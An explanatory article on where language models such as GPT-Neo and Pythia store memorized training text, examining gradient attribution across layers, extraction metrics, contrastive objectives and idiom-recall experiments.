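# Where language models store memorized training text: layers, gradients and attention heads

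## What does it mean to locate a memorized paragraph in a language model?

Large language models learn to predict the next word of a text. While training on enormous collections of documents, they also learn to reproduce some of them word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorization. A smaller line of work tries to locate a memorized passage by finding which of the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, produce it. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), a study that later work often returns to, examined GPT-Neo 125M, an open model with about 125 million weights.

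One of the passages they found in it comes from a newsletter sign-up form. Its first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) begin "headlines out of Washington never seem to slow. Subscribe to The D.C. Brief", include a request for an email address, and end partway through a sentence about promotional offers. Given those tokens, GPT-Neo produced the next 50 exactly as they appear in its training data: the magazine's name, TIME, then a line about unsubscribing, a mention of the terms of use, and a reCAPTCHA notice.

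Models also memorize passages from novels, which can lead to copyright disputes. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting thousands of words of the first Harry Potter book, nearly verbatim, from every commercial model tested. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of the first Harry Potter book when given its first few words. They point out that a court might treat such a model as an infringing copy, and that US copyright law allows infringing copies to be destroyed. When models memorize personal data, the worry is that they will leak it. Many methods for deleting such data from a trained model first locate the responsible weights and then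 alter them (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, *LACUNA*, 2026), so the data may remain if a method locates the wrong weights.

Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom the 2025 book study cites, argue that if a model outputs a long and distinctive text in response to a short prompt, its parameters must encode that text in some form, because the model has no other source to draw on. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the encoding is confined to a few identifiable parts of the network or spread across all of it.

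### Testing for memorized text

To test for memorization, experimenters usually split a text known to be in the training data into a prefix and a continuation. They give the model the prefix and let it continue by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model greedily produces it when prompted with some k-token passage that precedes it in the training data. Its example is a phone number that follows the words "My phone number is". Later studies also fixed the length of the continuation. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, call a sequence k-extractable when the model, given the first k tokens, produces exactly the next k. They set k at 32, while Stoehr and colleagues use 50.

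To score partial success, Stoehr and colleagues count the tokens that the model gets right before its first error. They call this count exact match (EM), and its maximum is 50. The memorization score in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) is more lenient because it is the share of all continuation tokens that match, including those after an error. Of 13,450 paragraphs, the 442 with an EM of 50 form the memorized set and the 12,422 with an EM of 10 or less form the non-memorized set, which leaves 586 in between. The sample is not representative of the training data, because Stoehr and colleagues had removed paragraphs with overrepresented words such as "license" and "copyright", and those in which fewer than half of the tokens were distinct.

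They also record the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. For a continuation of 50 tokens it is

NLL = −(1/50) · Σ log p(correct token | everything before it).

A low NLL means that the model gives high probability to the true text. The newsletter passage has an NLL of 1.074, or a typical probability of about 34% per token. That is enough for greedy decoding, which only requires the correct token to be more probable than any other at each step. But the chance of producing the whole 50-token continuation by random sampling is around 5 × 10⁻²⁴. A trademark notice from Major League Baseball also has an EM of 50, but its NLL is 0.259, or about 77% per token, so it is much more firmly memorized than the newsletter passage.

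The test can also miss paragraphs that a model has memorized. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, object that a single greedy query is unreliable because deployed models usually sample, so they compute the probability of the continuation instead. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found that Llama 1 13B fails the greedy test on one passage of *The Great Gatsby* because its most probable continuation differs slightly from Fitzgerald's wording. Yet under ordinary sampling the model produces the exact wording about one time in seven, and the chance is at least 36% if two near copies also count. On Wikipedia text, allowing near copies raised the share of sequences they could extract from OLMo 2 32B, a model with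 public training data, from 1.42% to 2.57%. A different prompt may also succeed where the original prefix fails. So GPT-Neo's weights may well store some of the 12,422 "non-memorized" paragraphs, even though greedy decoding from one prefix did not reproduce them.

The opposite problem is false positives, which are common with short matches. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with similar passages written after its training ended. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the passages it could not have seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore due to predictable text. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so false positives are less of a concern for a study that uses 50-token matches.

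The length of an exact match does not always show whether a model memorized the passage from a particular document. The Stanford AI Lab, in an account of work by Huang, Yang and Potts, describes a list of medical abbreviations that occurs only once in the training data of Pythia 6.9B and that the model completes perfectly. An earlier version of the model, saved before training reached that list, completed it just as well, so the completion did not come from a stored copy of that one document.

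Locating a memorized paragraph is different from locating a fact and from membership inference. Knowledge of a fact survives rewording, and a fact can be as short as one name given in answer to a question. Reciting a paragraph requires getting every token right in a long sequence, and Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) argue in *Guess or Recall?* that no single encoding at one point in the model can account for it. Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data. Stoehr and colleagues instead compare training text that the model recites with training text that it does not.

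### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Prashanth and colleagues use simple rules to divide memorized sequences into three kinds. Recited text has at least six duplicates in the training corpus. Reconstructed text follows a template with one obvious continuation, either a repeating phrase or a rising series of numbers such as a chapter index. Recollected text is everything else, meaning rare sequences without an obvious template. They chose six as the cut-off because perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) separates memorized from unmemorized sequences best at that point and becomes a poor guide when a text has many duplicates.

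Most memorized text is recited, and much of it is web boilerplate, liturgy and software licences. The newsletter form looks like a typical example. The share of memorized sequences that are recollected grows with model size, from 4.49% in a 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in a 12-billion-parameter one. Prashanth and colleagues link recitation mainly to copyright, since famous passages recur across the web, and recollection to privacy, since a person's details may appear only a few times.

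Reconstruction is difficult to locate because there may be no stored copy. A model can continue a numbered list that it never saw, perhaps using only a general ability to count. The boundaries between the three kinds of memorization are also disputed. Dentan and colleagues found that these kinds fit the model's attention patterns poorly and proposed a division into guessed and recalled text instead.

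### GPT-Neo, Pythia and the Pile

All of these rules require access to the training data. Without it, nobody can confirm that an output is a copy, count the duplicates, or check whether a passage appeared before or after a given point in training. Most developers do not publish their data, which is why much of the research relies on a few older open models.

GPT-Neo is a family of models intended as an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. It was trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text and code from 22 datasets. Larger GPT-Neo models memorize more, but Stoehr and colleagues chose the smallest because its individual weights are easier to inspect. Pythia, a later family, ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia models of every size were trained on the Pile in the same order, and checkpoints saved during training are available. The check on the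 medical abbreviations depended on one of these checkpoints.

The drawback is that the model they studied differs somewhat from the systems people use. Stoehr and colleagues caution that models trained further to follow instructions may memorize in an entirely different way.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-Neo and Pythia are transformers, like most current language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-Neo 125M has 12 layers. Researchers number layers from 0 and call those near the input lower and those near the output upper. The vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

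Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has four matrices. The query matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the vectors at this and all earlier positions into keys. The better a key matches the query, the more attention that position receives. The value matrix then extracts what the head will copy from each position, and the output matrix writes the mixture into the residual stream. If xⱼ is the vector at position j and αᵢⱼ the share of attention that position i pays to it (the shares add up to 1), the head adds

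W_O · Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

to the stream at position i. Queries and keys thus settle where a head looks, values and outputs what it carries over.

The other half of a layer is the MLP, a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. One matrix expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, and another maps the result back to the original size. Each layer of GPT-Neo 125M has 12 heads with four matrices each and one MLP with two, for a total of 50 matrices per layer and 600 across its 12 layers. Heads and layers are numbered from 0, so "head 2 in layer 1" is the third head of the second layer.

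During training, the NLL is the loss, the quantity to reduce. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes slightly, and training shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers can also compute the gradient on a finished model, without changing its weights, to see which weights affect the loss on a given paragraph.

### Four meanings of "where"

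With these parts on the table, the question of where a paragraph sits turns into at least four questions.

In the most literal sense, locating a paragraph means finding which weights changed when the model learned it. Nobody has that record for an ordinary model, so Boglioni and colleagues planted the text themselves. They continued training OLMo models on the details of 1,200 invented people in six groups, and let each group's data update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They therefore knew which weights had learned each group's details. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that studying a finished model cannot explain how training produced its behaviour.

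A researcher with only the finished model can use gradients to measure how sensitive the loss on the paragraph is to each weight. Stoehr and colleagues begin their search for weights this way, and they found that for memorized paragraphs, more of the gradient is in the lower layers. The researcher can also measure activity by looking at what each attention head attends to while the model generates the paragraph. However, a part of the model may be just as active on text that the model never memorized.

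The last approach is to disable or alter part of the model and check whether recitation stops. Ablation switches the part off, usually by setting it to zero. Activation patching is gentler and replaces an internal state with the one that arises on another input. Both show that recitation depends on a part, but not that the part holds the text. For example, deleting the table that turns tokens into vectors would stop the model from reciting the newsletter passage, but it would also stop all other sensible output. The same problem arises on a small scale with neurons. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the neurons localization methods pick out for one sequence tend to matter for other memorized sequences too.

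A toy model shows how far the four answers can differ. Suppose the correct next word is "unsubscribe" and the only alternative is "cancel", which has a fixed score of 2. The score of "unsubscribe" is a·b + d, where a is how strongly an early part of the model responds to any sign-up form, b is the strength of the link from that response to the word, and d is the model's general tendency to predict the word in web text. Before training on the newsletter, a = 1, b = 0 and d = 1, so "cancel" scores higher, 2 to 1. Training raises b to 4 and leaves a and d unchanged, so "unsubscribe" then scores higher, 5 to 2, with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

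| Part | Changed in learning? | Size of gradient now | Active in recall? | Does zeroing it stop recall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, response to sign-up forms | no | 0.19 | yes | yes |
| b, link to the word | yes | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| d, general leaning | no | 0.05 | yes | no |

Only b changed, but the loss is four times as sensitive to a, because the gradient on one factor of a product is proportional to the other factor. Someone who relied only on gradients would conclude that a stores the text, and an ablation would seem to confirm it. But a was there before the model trained on the newsletter, and removing it would also damage every other sign-up form.

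Suppose training had pushed b up to 8. The probability of "unsubscribe" would then exceed 99.9% and every gradient would fall below 0.01, but zeroing a or b would still stop the recall. Real memorized paragraphs tend to be similar, since their loss is usually already low. The overall size of their gradients is therefore a poor guide to how much any part matters, and the gradient's distribution across layers is more informative.

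## How do gradients on memorized paragraphs differ from layer to layer?

Stoehr and colleagues compared gradients across layers for the 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M recites in full and the 12,422 non-memorized ones. They took both sets from a sample of the Pile that Carlini and colleagues had assembled for *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. The sample lists 100-token passages and the number of times each occurs in the training data. The most frequent paragraph left after filtering occurs 40,382 times.

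Splitting the paragraphs by loss instead of EM would have given largely the same groups, but the low-loss group would have been less varied and contained more code. Stoehr and colleagues suspect this is because code allows fewer alternative phrasings.

For the gradients they used a batch of 50 paragraphs from each set. The loss covers only the continuation, tokens 50 to 100. For each weight θ they computed the gradient

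g = ∂NLL / ∂θ.

This gives one number per weight, far too many to inspect, so they reduced each of the 600 matrices to a single attribution score. For component c in layer l, with weights numbered by d, the score is

score(l, c) = max over d of |g(l, c, d)|,

or the largest gradient in the matrix, ignoring its sign. The result is a map with 12 rows for the layers and 50 columns for the components, one map for each set. The table that turns tokens into vectors is not on the map, although it lies below layer 0 and every prediction depends on it.

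### What the maximum hides

A matrix's score reflects only its most sensitive weight. In GPT-Neo 125M, each of a head's four matrices has 49,152 weights and each MLP matrix has about 2.36 million, so the score leaves out almost all of the gradient. Suppose two matrices have 100 weights each. In the first, one weight has a gradient of 1 and the rest have 0. In the second, every weight has a gradient of 0.3. The first matrix scores higher, 1 to 0.3. But if every weight moved by the same small amount in the direction that lowers the loss, the second matrix would lower it 30 times as much.

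Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, used a different measure for image classifiers. They divided the L2 norm of a layer's gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the square root of the number of weights in the layer. In the example, this gives 0.1 for the first matrix and 0.3 for the second, which reverses their ranking.

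The maximum also favours big matrices, because the largest of 2.36 million values tends to exceed the largest of 49,152 even if both come from the same distribution. Summing the scores within a layer creates the opposite bias. The total mostly reflects attention, because 48 of the 50 scores come from attention heads and only two come from the MLP matrices, even though those matrices hold two thirds of the weights.

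The result also depends on whether gradients are averaged before or after taking their absolute values. Stoehr and colleagues describe mean scores over a batch, but their formula averages the loss over the batch before taking the gradient. If a weight has a gradient of +0.4 on one paragraph and −0.4 on another, averaging first gives 0, whereas averaging the absolute values gives 0.4. Memorized boilerplate passages often resemble one another, so their gradients may cancel less than those of 50 unrelated passages.

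These are reasons to be careful when interpreting any single matrix, but they probably don't explain away the broad pattern across layers. In an appendix, Stoehr and colleagues also plotted the summed absolute gradients of each attention and MLP block. They describe the same trend there, with less gradient overall on memorized text and relatively more of it in the lower layers.

### Smaller gradients, with a larger share in the lower layers

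In the same appendix, they extended the comparison to partly memorized paragraphs and reported a gradient total for every layer. The last row below is calculated from their numbers.

| Layer | EM 0–10 | EM 11–29 | EM 30–49 | EM 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.84 | 2.49 | 1.97 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.05 | 1.31 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.71 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.37 | 1.88 | 1.21 | 0.96 |
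| 5 | 2.53 | 1.71 | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 12.06 | 4.35 | 1.61 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 6.76 | 3.22 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 8.58 | 4.27 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3.27 | 1.70 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 11 | 3.47 | 1.26 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| All layers | 53.01 | 27.14 | 14.30 | 9.71 |
| Share in layers 0–5 | 29% | 40% | 54% | 59% |

The total gradient on memorized text is less than a fifth of the total on non-memorized text. Memorized text also has the smaller gradient in each of the 12 layers, and in every layer the value falls at each step from the first column to the last. The share of the total from the lower half of the layers rises gradually from 29% to 59%, with no sign of a threshold at which a paragraph switches from one pattern to the other.

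The smaller gradients are unsurprising because the loss on memorized text is already low. For a single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This error scales every gradient further down the network.

The gradient shrinks by different factors in different layers, which changes each layer's share of the total. Between the first column and the last, the total for layers 0 to 5 drops from 15.54 to 5.70, a factor of 2.7, while the total for layers 6 to 11 drops from 37.47 to 4.01, a factor of 9.3. So "more gradient in the lower layers" is slightly misleading, because the gradient shrinks there too. The lower layers account for most of what remains because the gradient in the upper layers shrinks more.

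Much of the contrast comes from layers 6, 7 and 8, in the middle of the network, which hold 52% of the total on non-memorized text and 28% on memorized text. Without them, the share in layers 0 to 5 would be 61% for non-memorized text and 81% for memorized text, so the difference shrinks from 29 to 21 percentage points. The difference also doesn't depend on where one draws the line between lower and upper layers. If only layers 0 to 3 count as lower, their share is 20% for non-memorized text and 42% for memorized text.

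On memorized text, about 41% of the gradient is in the upper half of the layers. Layer 1 has the largest total, followed by layer 6, and layer 0 has one of the smaller totals.

### Two descriptions of the same result

Stoehr and colleagues seem to contradict themselves on this result. In the abstract, they describe gradients on memorized paragraphs as "being larger in lower model layers than gradients of non-memorized examples", but in the caption of the two-map figure, they associate memorized paragraphs with "lower absolute gradients in lower layers of the model".

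An invented model with two layers shows how both can come from the same data.

| | Memorized | Non-memorized |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient in the lower layer | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gradient in the upper layer | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Lower layer's share | 75% | 40% |

The lower layer's gradient is half as large on the memorized text as on the non-memorized text, but its share of the total is almost twice as large. Comparing absolute values and comparing shares therefore give opposite results for the lower layer.

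The printed totals for GPT-Neo have the same form. The sentence in the abstract is right if it refers to shares of the gradient, but wrong for every layer if it refers to absolute size. The rest of the paper also fits the reading about shares. In the main text, Stoehr and colleagues first say that non-memorized paragraphs have larger gradients and then that memorized ones have more gradient flow in lower layers, which only makes sense if the second statement is relative. In the conclusion, they contrast memorized text, which has more gradient flow in lower layers, with non-memorized text, which has more in higher layers. The remark under the figure is true, but it singles out the lower layers, although what it describes holds in every layer and is least pronounced in the lower ones.

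Dentan and colleagues, for instance, repeat the ambiguous version of the finding, writing that memorized samples have larger gradients in the lower layers. In GPT-Neo, an average non-memorized paragraph has a larger gradient in those layers than a memorized one, so a large gradient there would not identify memorized text, although the summary could easily suggest that it would. A detector would have to use the ratio of gradients between layers.

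Whether memorized examples produce larger or smaller gradients than other examples can also depend on when one measures them. Maini and colleagues gave 10% of their training images a wrong label, which the network can only learn by memorizing the image. In the middle of training, these images contributed as much to the gradient as the other 90% together, or roughly ten times as much per image. The network still got most of them wrong then, so their loss was high. When Stoehr and colleagues computed GPT-Neo's gradients, the model had finished training and already predicted the memorized paragraphs well. Maini and colleagues also found no layer that received much more gradient from the mislabelled images than from the correctly labelled ones, although their networks and the kind of memorization they studied differ greatly from a language model reciting paragraphs.

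### The contrastive objective

A raw gradient cannot separate weights that matter for one paragraph from weights that matter for English text in general. If a matrix helps the model to predict commas, it will have a gradient on a memorized paragraph that contains commas. To filter out such weights, Stoehr and colleagues combined the two sets of paragraphs in one objective, which they minimized:

C(θ) = −NLL(m; θ) + D_KL(controls; θ, θ₀).

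Here m is one memorized paragraph, θ is the current weights and θ₀ is the original weights. Because of the minus sign, minimizing C raises the loss on m. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. It compares the changed model's predictions on a batch of non-memorized paragraphs with the original model's, so any change in predictions on these controls adds a penalty. Stoehr and colleagues computed the gradient of C for 50 memorized paragraphs, each with a new random batch of controls, and aggregated the results.

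Changing the weights that handle commas would raise the loss on the memorized paragraph, but it would also affect the controls, and the resulting penalty would cancel the gain. Changing a weight that affects only the memorized paragraph avoids this penalty, so minimizing C should concentrate the changes in such weights.

However, the penalty has no effect at the start. Write p(v) for the current model's probability of token v and q(v) for the original model's. For one prediction the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(v) · log(p(v)/q(v)). If a weight changes slightly and p′(v) is the resulting rate of change of p(v), the divergence changes at the rate

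Σ p′(v) · [log(p(v)/q(v)) + 1].

At the original weights, p and q are equal, so every logarithm is zero and only Σ p′(v) remains. That sum is also zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The KL term therefore has zero gradient at θ₀, where it is at its minimum. The same holds if the two distributions are swapped.

At the original weights, then, the gradient of C is the gradient of the loss on the memorized paragraph with the sign reversed. The attribution score ignores signs, so a contrastive score from the first step is identical to the raw score for the same paragraph (apart from rounding or any randomness in the forward pass), regardless of which controls are in the batch.

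Stoehr and colleagues report that the contrastive map resembles the earlier maps and that the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 stands out again. They do not describe changing the weights before scoring. If they did not change them, the contrastive map had to resemble the map for memorized text whatever the controls were, so the agreement is not independent evidence for that matrix. The same applies to the 0.1% of weights they later selected for fine-tuning, because they fixed this selection before the first update.

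The controls come into play from the second step onwards. Take two weights u and v, both measured as changes from their original values, and suppose that the loss on the memorized paragraph rises at a rate of 1 with each of them. The controls depend only on v, and the penalty for moving it is 5v². Then

C = −u − v + 5v².

At u = v = 0, the gradient is −1 for both weights, so they get the same score, although v matters to ordinary text and u does not. After both move to 0.1, the gradient for u is still −1, but for v it is −1 + 10 · 0.1 = 0, so only u keeps moving. The objective affects the two weights differently, but the difference appears only over several steps, so a score from the first step cannot capture it.

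In the method that inspired this one, the control examples count from the outset. Maini and colleagues ranked parts of an image classifier by the gradient of

loss on the memorized example − average loss on a random training batch.

The second term is an ordinary loss rather than a distance from the original model, so its gradient on a random batch is generally not zero at the original weights. A weight with a gradient of 0.5 on both the example and the batch gets a score of 0 and is excluded. But a weight with a gradient of 0 on the example and −0.5 on the batch gets a score of 0.5, even though the memorized example does not depend on it. The KL penalty avoids this mistake, but its gradient is zero on the first step.

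### Limits of the comparison

The numbers in the table come from one model with 125 million weights. A batch of 50 paragraphs is about 11% of the memorized set but 0.4% of the non-memorized set, and Stoehr and colleagues do not report how much the layer totals vary from batch to batch. The trend is steady over four groups, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but the exact shares could change with another batch, particularly because a few matrices with very large maxima can dominate a layer's total.

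Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from a second family of models in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They examined Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout training. For each model, they sampled 32 recited sequences, 32 recollected sequences and two control groups of 32 sequences that the model does not reproduce. Sequences in one control group have more than five copies in the training data, and those in the other have at most five. At each checkpoint, they simulated a training update on a batch that included the sampled sequences, and averaged the gradient on each sequence along the path from the old weights to the new ones. They call the norm of this average the test sensitivity.

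In Pythia, memorized sequences were most sensitive in the lower layers at every stage of training. This fits the GPT-Neo result, though it describes memorized text on its own, not its share relative to the controls. Recited sequences in Pythia had the highest total sensitivity of the four groups, whereas memorized paragraphs in GPT-Neo had the lowest gradients. Eichin and colleagues used a norm over all weights in the Pythia study, while the GPT-Neo study used a maximum per matrix. The Pythia study also computed the loss over the whole sequence, including the opening tokens that serve only as a prompt in the GPT-Neo study. It is unclear whether these differences explain the reversal. Small gradients do not seem to be a general mark of memorized text, but the lower layers are prominent in both model families.

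In Pythia, the simulated updates changed the input embeddings more than any other group of weights. GPT-Neo's layer shares might look different if they included its input embeddings.

A more basic problem is that the two sets of paragraphs in GPT-Neo differ in predictability as well as memorization. Of the five memorized paragraphs that Stoehr and colleagues present as representative, two are web-page code. A third is a sign-up notice from *The Nation*, whose prefix contains the phrase "three actions in your inbox every week" and then begins the same sentence again. The model could produce the first tokens of the continuation by copying from the prompt, without having stored them. The partly memorized groups don't separate the effects of memorization and predictability, because a paragraph with a higher EM is usually also easier to predict, so either could produce the smooth shift.

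Dentan and colleagues think predictability explains much of the GPT-Neo result. They accept the result as valid but consider it unlikely to extend to all forms of memorization. In their work on Pythia, the lower layers mattered mainly for memorized samples they class as guessed, meaning that the continuation largely follows from the prefix. This evidence comes from attention patterns in models at least 20 times larger, so it does not directly test the gradient result, but it strengthens the concern that the result may not generalize.

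A better control group would be paragraphs that the model predicts equally well but has not memorized. The non-memorized set contains few of these, because a model that gives the correct tokens high probability will normally generate them, and the paragraph then counts as memorized. Text written after the model's training could supply more. If the model completes such a passage correctly, it must have done so without a stored copy. A lower-layer share near 59% on these passages would mean that the pattern reflects predictable text and not memorization.

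## Why do lower layers stand out?

Part of the gradient pattern follows from calculus alone. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, work through the steps in order to interpret what a single training update writes into a language model. Suppose the model gives each token k a score z(k), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p(k). If t is the correct token, the loss is

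−log p(t) = −z(t) + log Σ exp(z(k)).

The derivative of this loss with respect to each score is p(t) − 1 for the correct token and p(k) for every other token. The error signal at the output is therefore the predicted distribution minus a distribution that puts all its probability on the correct token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, the error would be zero.

Backpropagation carries this error down through the network by multiplying it by the derivatives of each layer it passes. The gradient of a weight is then the activation coming into the weight times the error arriving at its output. For a whole matrix W and a text with several positions,

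∂L/∂W = Σ x(i)ᵀ · δ(i),

where x(i) is the vector that enters the matrix at position i and δ(i) is the error that reaches its output there.

For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens might give the correct token in a memorized passage a probability of 0.75 and the others 0.15 and 0.10, so the errors are −0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. In an ordinary passage, the probabilities might be 0.05, 0.57 and 0.38, so the errors are −0.95, 0.57 and 0.38, each 3.8 times as large as in the memorized passage. In this example, the activations and derivatives multiply the error by 1.2 for a weight in a lower layer and by 0.8 for a weight in an upper layer.

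| | Correct token at 0.05 | Correct token at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of error on the correct token | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Gradient in the lower layer | 1.14 | 0.30 |
| Gradient in the upper layer | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Lower layer's share | 60% | 60% |

Both gradients shrink by a factor of 3.8, so the shares stay the same. Confidence explains why memorized paragraphs have a smaller total gradient, but not the shift between layers that Stoehr and colleagues found. In their GPT-Neo totals, the gradient is smaller for memorized text than for non-memorized text by a factor that ranges from 2.2 in layer 0 to about 13 in layer 11. Something besides the size of the error must differ between the two sets of paragraphs. It could be the activations, the derivatives, the mix of wrong tokens in the error, or the positions where the error occurs.

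### A few uncertain tokens

The example unrealistically treats all the tokens in a paragraph as equally easy. The Major League Baseball notice has an average loss of 0.259. Suppose that 40 of the 50 tokens in its continuation have a probability of 0.99. To reach that average, the other ten would need a probability of about 0.285 each. Greedy decoding could still get them right. The 40 easy tokens would have a combined error of 0.4 and the ten hard ones 7.15, or 95% of the total.

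If real memorized paragraphs look like this, their gradient comes mostly from a few hard tokens. These might be tokens that begin a new sentence, or tokens where versions of the same boilerplate diverge. In ordinary text the model is uncertain about most tokens, so many more of them contribute to the gradient. The difference between layers could then arise because the hard tokens in memorized text depend more on lower layers than the average token does, whether or not those hard tokens are themselves memorized.

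This explanation has not been tested. Stoehr and colleagues averaged the loss over the continuation before computing gradients, which combines the contributions of all its tokens. One could test the explanation by computing the gradient for each token separately and comparing memorized and non-memorized tokens that have the same probability.

### Templates

Web code and sign-up forms are common among the memorized paragraphs, and a model might continue these with general pattern-matching in its lower layers. The Pythia study by Eichin and colleagues partly tests this because it excluded text with repeated substrings, more than five digits, excessive capitalization or certain characters typical of code. Memorized sequences were still most sensitive in the lower layers, so code and repetition cannot be the whole explanation.

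However, boilerplate prose can pass this filter. Eichin and colleagues used Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile. A passage that still has more than five copies there probably appears in documents that otherwise differ, as a privacy notice would. Nobody has repeated the GPT-Neo comparison without the templates.

### The default pattern of the architecture

Lower layers may also receive larger gradients on any text, because of how the network is built. GPT-Neo and Pythia use a design known as Pre-LN, which normalizes the vector x before each attention or MLP layer F and then adds the result back:

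x + F(LN(x)).

As the error travels back down the network, each layer passes on an unchanged copy and adds a term to it. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) derives that, in an untrained network, the variance of the error can only grow towards the input, assuming the added terms are independent with an average of zero. If each of 12 layers added 10% to the variance, the error would be about 1.8 times as large at the bottom as at the top.

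*NormFormer* (2021) reports that early layers in Pre-LN models receive significantly larger gradients than later ones. *Mix-LN* (2024) adds that deeper layers end up changing their input very little, because the spread of values in the residual stream grows during training and normalization divides by that spread. But *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) found almost equal gradients across the MLP layers of an untrained Pre-LN model with six encoder and six decoder layers.

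The architecture cannot explain why memorized and non-memorized paragraphs differ in GPT-Neo, since the same network processed both and the non-memorized paragraphs had only 29% of their gradient in the lower half. Because of the architecture, though, a peak in the lower layers is weak evidence of memorization unless ordinary text lacks one. This matters for Pythia, where the main result on sensitivity by layer is for memorized sequences.

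### Recognizing the passage

Stoehr and colleagues favour the explanation that memorization itself involves the lower layers. Before a model can recite a passage, it has to identify the passage from the prefix. Lower layers could build a representation that identifies the text, and later positions could access it through attention.

The way gradients travel makes this plausible. The GPT-Neo loss covers only the continuation, so the error can reach most prefix positions only through later positions that attend to them. The last MLP layer has no attention above it to carry the error back, so these positions contribute nothing to its gradient. Katz and colleagues point out the same effect in prompts where only the final prediction counts. In lower layers, every position that influences the continuation can contribute. If recitation depends strongly on particular words in the prefix, some of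 its gradient should appear in the lower layers.

Katz and colleagues computed updates that would teach GPT2-xl new answers to 100 short factual prompts, such as a new city for "Lionel Messi plays for", and measured where the errors fell. The errors were largest on the words naming the subject in the first layers, and on the last word of the prompt around the second quarter of the layers. Most other errors were close to zero. This supports the idea that lower layers help identify what a prompt is about. But the model had not memorized the new answers, so errors can concentrate in lower layers even without memorization.

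Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence on recall in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*. They tested whether models could supply the last word of 814 English idioms, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". They included only idioms of at least four words, and excluded those whose ending most of their test models could guess from a fragment or whose last word closely resembled another word in the phrase. GPT-2 medium completed 364 idioms and GPT-2 large 392. Two BERT models, which fill in a masked word instead of continuing a text, completed 230 and 305.

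Haviv and colleagues tracked predictions through the network by applying the model's output matrix to the vector after each layer, as if that layer were the last. This gives every word a provisional rank and probability. For memorized idioms, the word the model eventually predicted started at an average rank of about 6,000 in GPT-2 medium and 3,000 in GPT-2 large. It then climbed almost to the top while its probability stayed low. The probability rose sharply only afterwards, to more than 0.6 in all four models, compared with about 0.2 for idioms the models failed to complete and snippets from Wikipedia. Haviv and colleagues conclude that early layers retrieve the memorized word and upper layers raise the model's confidence in it. They saw the same two phases in 786 facts that GPT-2 medium completed correctly.

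They then intervened on 100 memorized idioms in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They zeroed either the ten most influential MLP neurons or all the others, in runs of up to three consecutive layers. Zeroing all but the top ten in the first layer changed every prediction and pushed the correct word below rank 6,000 on average. The same intervention on the second to fourth layers pushed it down about 60 places. When they intervened at the eleventh layer or above, the correct word nearly always stayed in first place, although its probability fell by up to 33%.

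The intervention shows that recall depends on the early layers, but it was applied only to memorized idioms, so the first MLP layer may do something the model needs to process any text.

The climb in rank is also a weaker sign of memorization than the averages suggest. When Haviv and colleagues grouped GPT-2 medium's memorized idioms by their trajectories, 55% fell into a group where the answer already ranked near the top at the start. They also trained a classifier to separate memorized from non-memorized idioms. For GPT-2 medium, it was right 84.6% of the time when given the probabilities at every layer, but only 63.2% when given the ranks, compared with 50% by chance. The "early" improvement in rank also extends past the middle of the network in GPT-2 large, continuing until layer 20 of 36.

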